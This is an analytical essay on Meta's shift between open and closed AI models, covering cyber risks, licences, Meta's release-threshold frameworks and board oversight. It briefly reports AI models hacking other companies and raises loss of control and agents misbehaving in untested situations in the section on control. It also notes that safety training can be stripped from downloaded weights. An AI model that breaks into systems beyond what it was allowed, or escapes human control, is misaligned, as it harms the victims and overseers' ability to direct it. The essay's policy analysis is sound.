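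AI is also helping defenders on a large scale. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but he did not single out open models.

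Defenders also have a head start as long as the best closed models stay ahead of open ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in its cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). If the gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a new hacking ability appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anybody can download.

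They can use that time only if they have access to the closed model and can install the repairs. Hugging Face had access, but the guardrails got in the way. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing code helps outsiders check a repair, but it can also show attackers where the vulnerability is. Half a year is plenty of time for a company that updates its software automatically, but not for one that takes a year to replace an old system.

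On this evidence, AI strengthens both sides, and open weights have helped both. No one has measured which side they have helped more. The balance may also differ between countries. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told TIME in 2024 that AI-powered cyberattacks were a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. Zuckerberg's argument that well-equipped institutions will keep bad actors in check is least convincing in those countries.

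### Does open release spread power?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI leaves the same companies in control of the main sources of power. A company needs vast computing power, data and labour to train a leading model, and an established platform to reach large numbers of users. A start-up that downloads Llama gets none of these, so it must still buy or rent chips, often from one of the large cloud companies, and it depends on Meta or another rich developer for the next model. The company that released the model may also benefit, because outside developers improve it and build products that fit its systems.

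Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this. They think open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips less concentrated, but they expect more competition among businesses that build on models. They estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A firm that downloads the weights avoids that cost, and the saving is far larger for today's leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

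Competition has also made AI much cheaper to use. In AISI's simulated network attack, a run of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same amount would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack.

Open weights also spread the power to decide what a model may do. Users of a hosted model must follow its owner's rules. When those rules stopped Hugging Face's work, it could choose a different model, even though it could not have trained one like it. LeCun wants the same freedom for countries that cannot afford to train a leading model. Open weights make these countries less dependent on the owner of the current leading model, though Widder, West and Whittaker are right that this doesn't give them the means to train the next one.

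This benefit is smaller when Meta offers only hosted access. Zuckerberg's service is free, but people who want more computing power than it provides will bid for it through what he calls a "dynamic auction mechanism". In his example of the superintelligent lawyers, two opponents would start with the same free lawyer, but the richer one could pay for it to think longer. An auction might keep prices low, but it would not give the two sides equal resources.

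Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open AI for much the same defensive reasons as Delangue. But in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), he says that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if they were fully open source. He wants as much competition as possible.

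### Whether anyone can control it

Anthony Aguirre asked whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and wider distribution would not resolve that question. He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. If no one knows how to control a superintelligence, giving one to everyone multiplies the number of uncontrolled systems.

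Zuckerberg's answer relies on users' trust and on agents restraining one another. Trust earned in everyday use is limited evidence of safety, because an agent can book travel reliably for a year and still behave badly in a situation its user has never put it in. Agents can also restrain one another only if they have different faults. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on one model, those applications may all fail in the same way. A billion copies of Meta's agent would be a poor check on each other if they shared a dangerous flaw.

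A variety of models from different developers would be a better check, and open weights make that variety easier to achieve. Hugging Face used one company's model, GLM-5.2, to help contain another's. But GLM-5.2 was analysing the traces of an intrusion while people directed the response, and the attacking models were far less capable than the superintelligence Zuckerberg describes. We can therefore learn little from the episode about whether superintelligent systems would keep each other in check, or whether humans would stay in control while they did.

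Aguirre's question is just as hard for closed labs to answer. OpenAI did not release its models' weights, and the models still broke into another company. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development for both open and closed developers.

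## What has Meta withheld, and for what reasons?

Meta held back parts of its AI research long before it had models to sell. At first it usually cited a particular harm, such as cheating at online poker or imitating someone's voice. From 2023 its licences also protected its business. In 2026 it began selling access to its best models without releasing their weights, which Meta says it withholds partly for safety.

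### Poker, voices and a missing Llama

In July 2019 Noam Brown of FAIR and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University presented Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Their paper in *Science* explained the method and included pseudocode, an outline of the main steps that a computer can't run. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money, and they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefit. Training Pluribus had cost only about $150 in computing time, so almost any cheat with the code could have afforded to train a superhuman player. Rebuilding the program from the paper would have taken far more skill.

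Voicebox, which Meta announced in June 2023, could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. The paper also described a detector that could tell real speech from Voicebox's output, but outsiders could not test it properly without the model.

A month later Meta released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The accompanying paper also gave results for a 34-billion-parameter model, which Meta was delaying because the team had not had time to red-team it enough, meaning to try deliberately to make it misbehave. Meta never released that model in its original form, but in August it released Code Llama, a family of programming models that included a version of the 34-billion-parameter model trained further on code. That version probably retained much of what the original had learned.

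Meta withheld some later models for reasons other than misuse. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta then moved on to a new family of models.

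Meta also used unreleased versions of Llama 4, tuned for specific tasks, to raise its published test scores. The version people could download scored lower, and Meta later admitted what it had done, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026).

### The Llama licences

The Llama 2 licence allowed commercial use, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta. Very few companies are that large, and several of them compete with Meta. The licence also banned certain uses of the model and prohibited using its output to improve a rival language model. The Llama 3 licence kept these terms and required developers to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" on their products, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. Meta relaxed the rule about output in July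 2024, when it released Llama 3.1.

Joelle Pineau defended the Llama 2 licence to The Verge in October 2023, saying that Meta had to balance the benefits of sharing against the potential costs to its business. She also argued that existing open-source licences did not suit software trained on vast amounts of outside data. The second point might justify writing a new licence, but it doesn't explain a limit on companies with 700 million users. The limit makes sense as a way to stop Meta's largest rivals from using its work for free.

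### Publication review and departures

In autumn 2025 The Information reported that FAIR's researchers had to put their papers through additional review before publishing. According to heise's *FAIR*, which summarises the report, Meta wanted them to work more on products and publish less because other companies could benefit from their results. Some researchers felt the review intruded on their freedom, and Yann LeCun reportedly considered leaving.

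A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, because a review can delay a paper or discourage someone from writing it without anyone forbidding publication. Outsiders know about Voicebox because Meta announced the model and said it was withholding it, but they can't count the papers that researchers never submitted.

Pineau had already left by then. She announced her departure in April 2025, and her last day was 30 May. She wrote that she was making room for others to continue the work, and did not cite a dispute over openness. LeCun announced on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year because, he said, an independent company would give his research a broader impact. Neither announcement is evidence that the publication review drove them out.

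### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta's leading models now come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, headed by Alexandr Wang. He had co-founded the data company Scale AI, and became Meta's first chief AI officer in 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale. His organisation released these models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Access at release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's own apps; a private API for selected partners |
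| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Paid API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, with a plan to release the weights |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Downloadable weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision about the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Paid API and Meta's coding tool |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Downloadable weights |

Kahn points out that the first Muse Spark was even more closed than rivals' paid models, because most outside developers could not get it at any price. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. In June, Wang told Bloomberg that the old open-source approach no longer suited Meta's most advanced models. He said Meta had kept Muse Spark closed after early training showed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*.

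Wang's explanation is compatible with Meta's published results, though they don't show how dangerous the weights would have been. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of dangerous requests on one biological-weapons test, but refusals offer much less protection when users can retrain the model. Meta can also monitor what people do in its own app. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) accordingly concluded that the safeguards made the risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant.

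Muse Glimmer was a much safer candidate for release. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, training a smaller model to learn from Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. On the same day, Meta said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026).

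By the time Meta did so, it had two better models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to open the weights. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) then introduced Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full as Meta's most capable models. Meta offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding tool, and said Muse Wonder would go first to paying users of its personal assistant. Everyone else would get specialised models that Meta planned to develop later using Muse Wonder. So people who don't pay will wait for the benefits of Meta's best model, even though Zuckerberg's safety argument depends on access for everyone.

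Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, followed three days after Wonder. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. That design reduces the computation needed, but all the weights still have to fit in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Several hosting companies offered it from the first day, so people without such machines could rent it from someone other than Meta.

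Meta gave this version extra safety training because it would have to work without the safeguards around Meta's own services. The model's documentation, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), still recommends that users add their own guardrails. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the training lowered the model's score on a general index of AI ability by about one point. That is a small drop, but safeguards added late in training are easier to remove than those built in earlier.

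### The Muse Spark Open licence

Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or put it in their own software without paying. According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert says the requirement applies to a company that deploys the model and whose whole business brings in more than $20 million a month. Riley's limit is a twelfth of Lambert's, so many more hosting firms would reach it.

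Both versions would affect far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million users. They also have an obvious commercial purpose, because a successful hosting firm that offers Muse Spark Open competes with Meta's paid API, and the separate agreement lets Meta ask for a share of the money. Lambert notes that other makers of open models use revenue limits in the same way.

The licence also bans military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires a label on products. Lambert says the terms extend to the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use that output as training data. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he still thinks the complicated terms could slow adoption.

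A licence is weak protection against deliberate misuse. A bank or a software company will follow the terms because Meta can sue it, but a criminal who downloads the model has little reason to follow them. The infrastructure ban could even hinder defence. Zuckerberg wants AI to help secure critical systems, yet a power company might hesitate to use Muse Spark Open on its own network.

### How the release thresholds work

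Meta first published formal rules for its most advanced models in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The rules covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and under them Meta would classify models as moderate, high or critical risk. It would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Meta said it expected to update the framework.

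It replaced those rules on the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. Under the new rules, a decision goes roughly like this:

1. Staff and outside experts describe a catastrophic outcome and the ways an AI system could help bring it about. One example is a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex biological laboratory work.
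2. Staff test the model before adding safeguards, giving it tools that could increase its abilities.
3. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign it a risk level.
4. If the level is too high, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk for the planned form of release.
5. One of the two executives approves the release, asks for more tests or requires stronger safeguards.

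A moderate-risk model shows relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes described. A high-risk model could contribute substantially if Meta deployed it. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could, by itself, contribute substantially. It is also critical if deploying it would make possible an attack that otherwise couldn't happen and Meta could not contain the risk in the planned form of release. The old rules required Meta to stop developing a critical model, but the 2026 rules let Meta continue if it can bring the risk within acceptable levels.

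Under its rules, Meta counts an outcome only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This strict exclusion guards against risk building up from one release to the next. If Meta applies the test as written, it can't justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a Chinese one that people can already download.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the same standards to open models, API access and closed models. The outcome can still differ, because some safeguards work only when Meta runs the model. If monitoring users' requests would lower a model's risk from high to moderate, Meta could offer the model in an app but could not release its weights without a substitute for the monitoring.

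By October Meta was using the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and said that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report soon. For an open-weight model, the full report should come out before the weights, because Meta can't recall them if outsiders find a mistake in the report.

### Who decides

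The April rules gave Wang, as chief AI officer, the final say over releases. He also ran the organisation that built the models, so he had to judge the risks of products he was responsible for making successful. The board of directors had only general oversight of compliance.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. This is an improvement because the people racing to meet the standard would no longer set it. Its effect depends on details the essay leaves out, including whether the directors can block a release and whether they will have their own experts or rely on Meta's staff.

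The directors' independence is also limited, because shareholders elect them and Zuckerberg controls 61 percent of Meta's shareholder votes, according to Fortune. He could replace a board that blocked a model he badly wanted to release.

The essay also gives the directors no role when Meta decides to withhold a model. Zuckerberg considers withholding dangerous too, so those decisions also need independent review.

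### Safety and money

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not sell access to its models. That was mostly true, although he had told investors a year earlier that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share. In July 2026, Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. Cryptopolitan's *Meta offers its AI model for the first time, with a price* reported that outside developers would pay $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Aragon Research's *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release* described this as a change in Meta's business model.

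If Meta now released the weights of Muse Wonder without restrictions, other companies could host the model and undercut Meta's price. Meta also has an investment in AI to recover, which Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, puts at more than $100 billion. Witman reports that the chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for both security and performance reasons. "Performance" could refer to the difficulty of running such large models elsewhere, or to Meta's wish to keep its lead over competitors. Zuckerberg raised both concerns in 2025.

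Releasing models can also serve Meta's business. Nolan thinks Meta may have returned to open weights to regain momentum after disappointing models, and that the return gives it a political argument for support in Washington. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so it gives Meta little reason to open its most powerful ones.

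The order of the 2026 releases doesn't show whether safety or money mattered more to Meta, because a more capable model is both more dangerous to give away and more valuable to sell. A company worried only about biological weapons and one worried only about revenue might both release Glimmer first and keep Wonder closed. Both motives show in Muse Spark Open. Meta made the model slightly worse to make it safer, and also set a revenue limit unrelated to safety.

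The safety reason is easiest to believe for Pluribus and Voicebox, where the danger was specific and Meta was not selling the system. It is plausible for the first Muse Spark, because Wang named a biological risk. But Meta has not explained publicly why it could release a more capable version six months later. Its safeguards might have improved, or new tests might have shown that the risk was smaller than Meta feared.

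The most useful evidence about Muse Wonder would be a test of what an attacker could do with its weights after removing the safeguards. Meta's rules don't require it to publish such a test for a model it plans only to host, because under those rules Meta assesses the remaining risk for the type of release it has proposed. A model can therefore stay closed for years without anyone outside Meta learning whether its weights would have failed the test.
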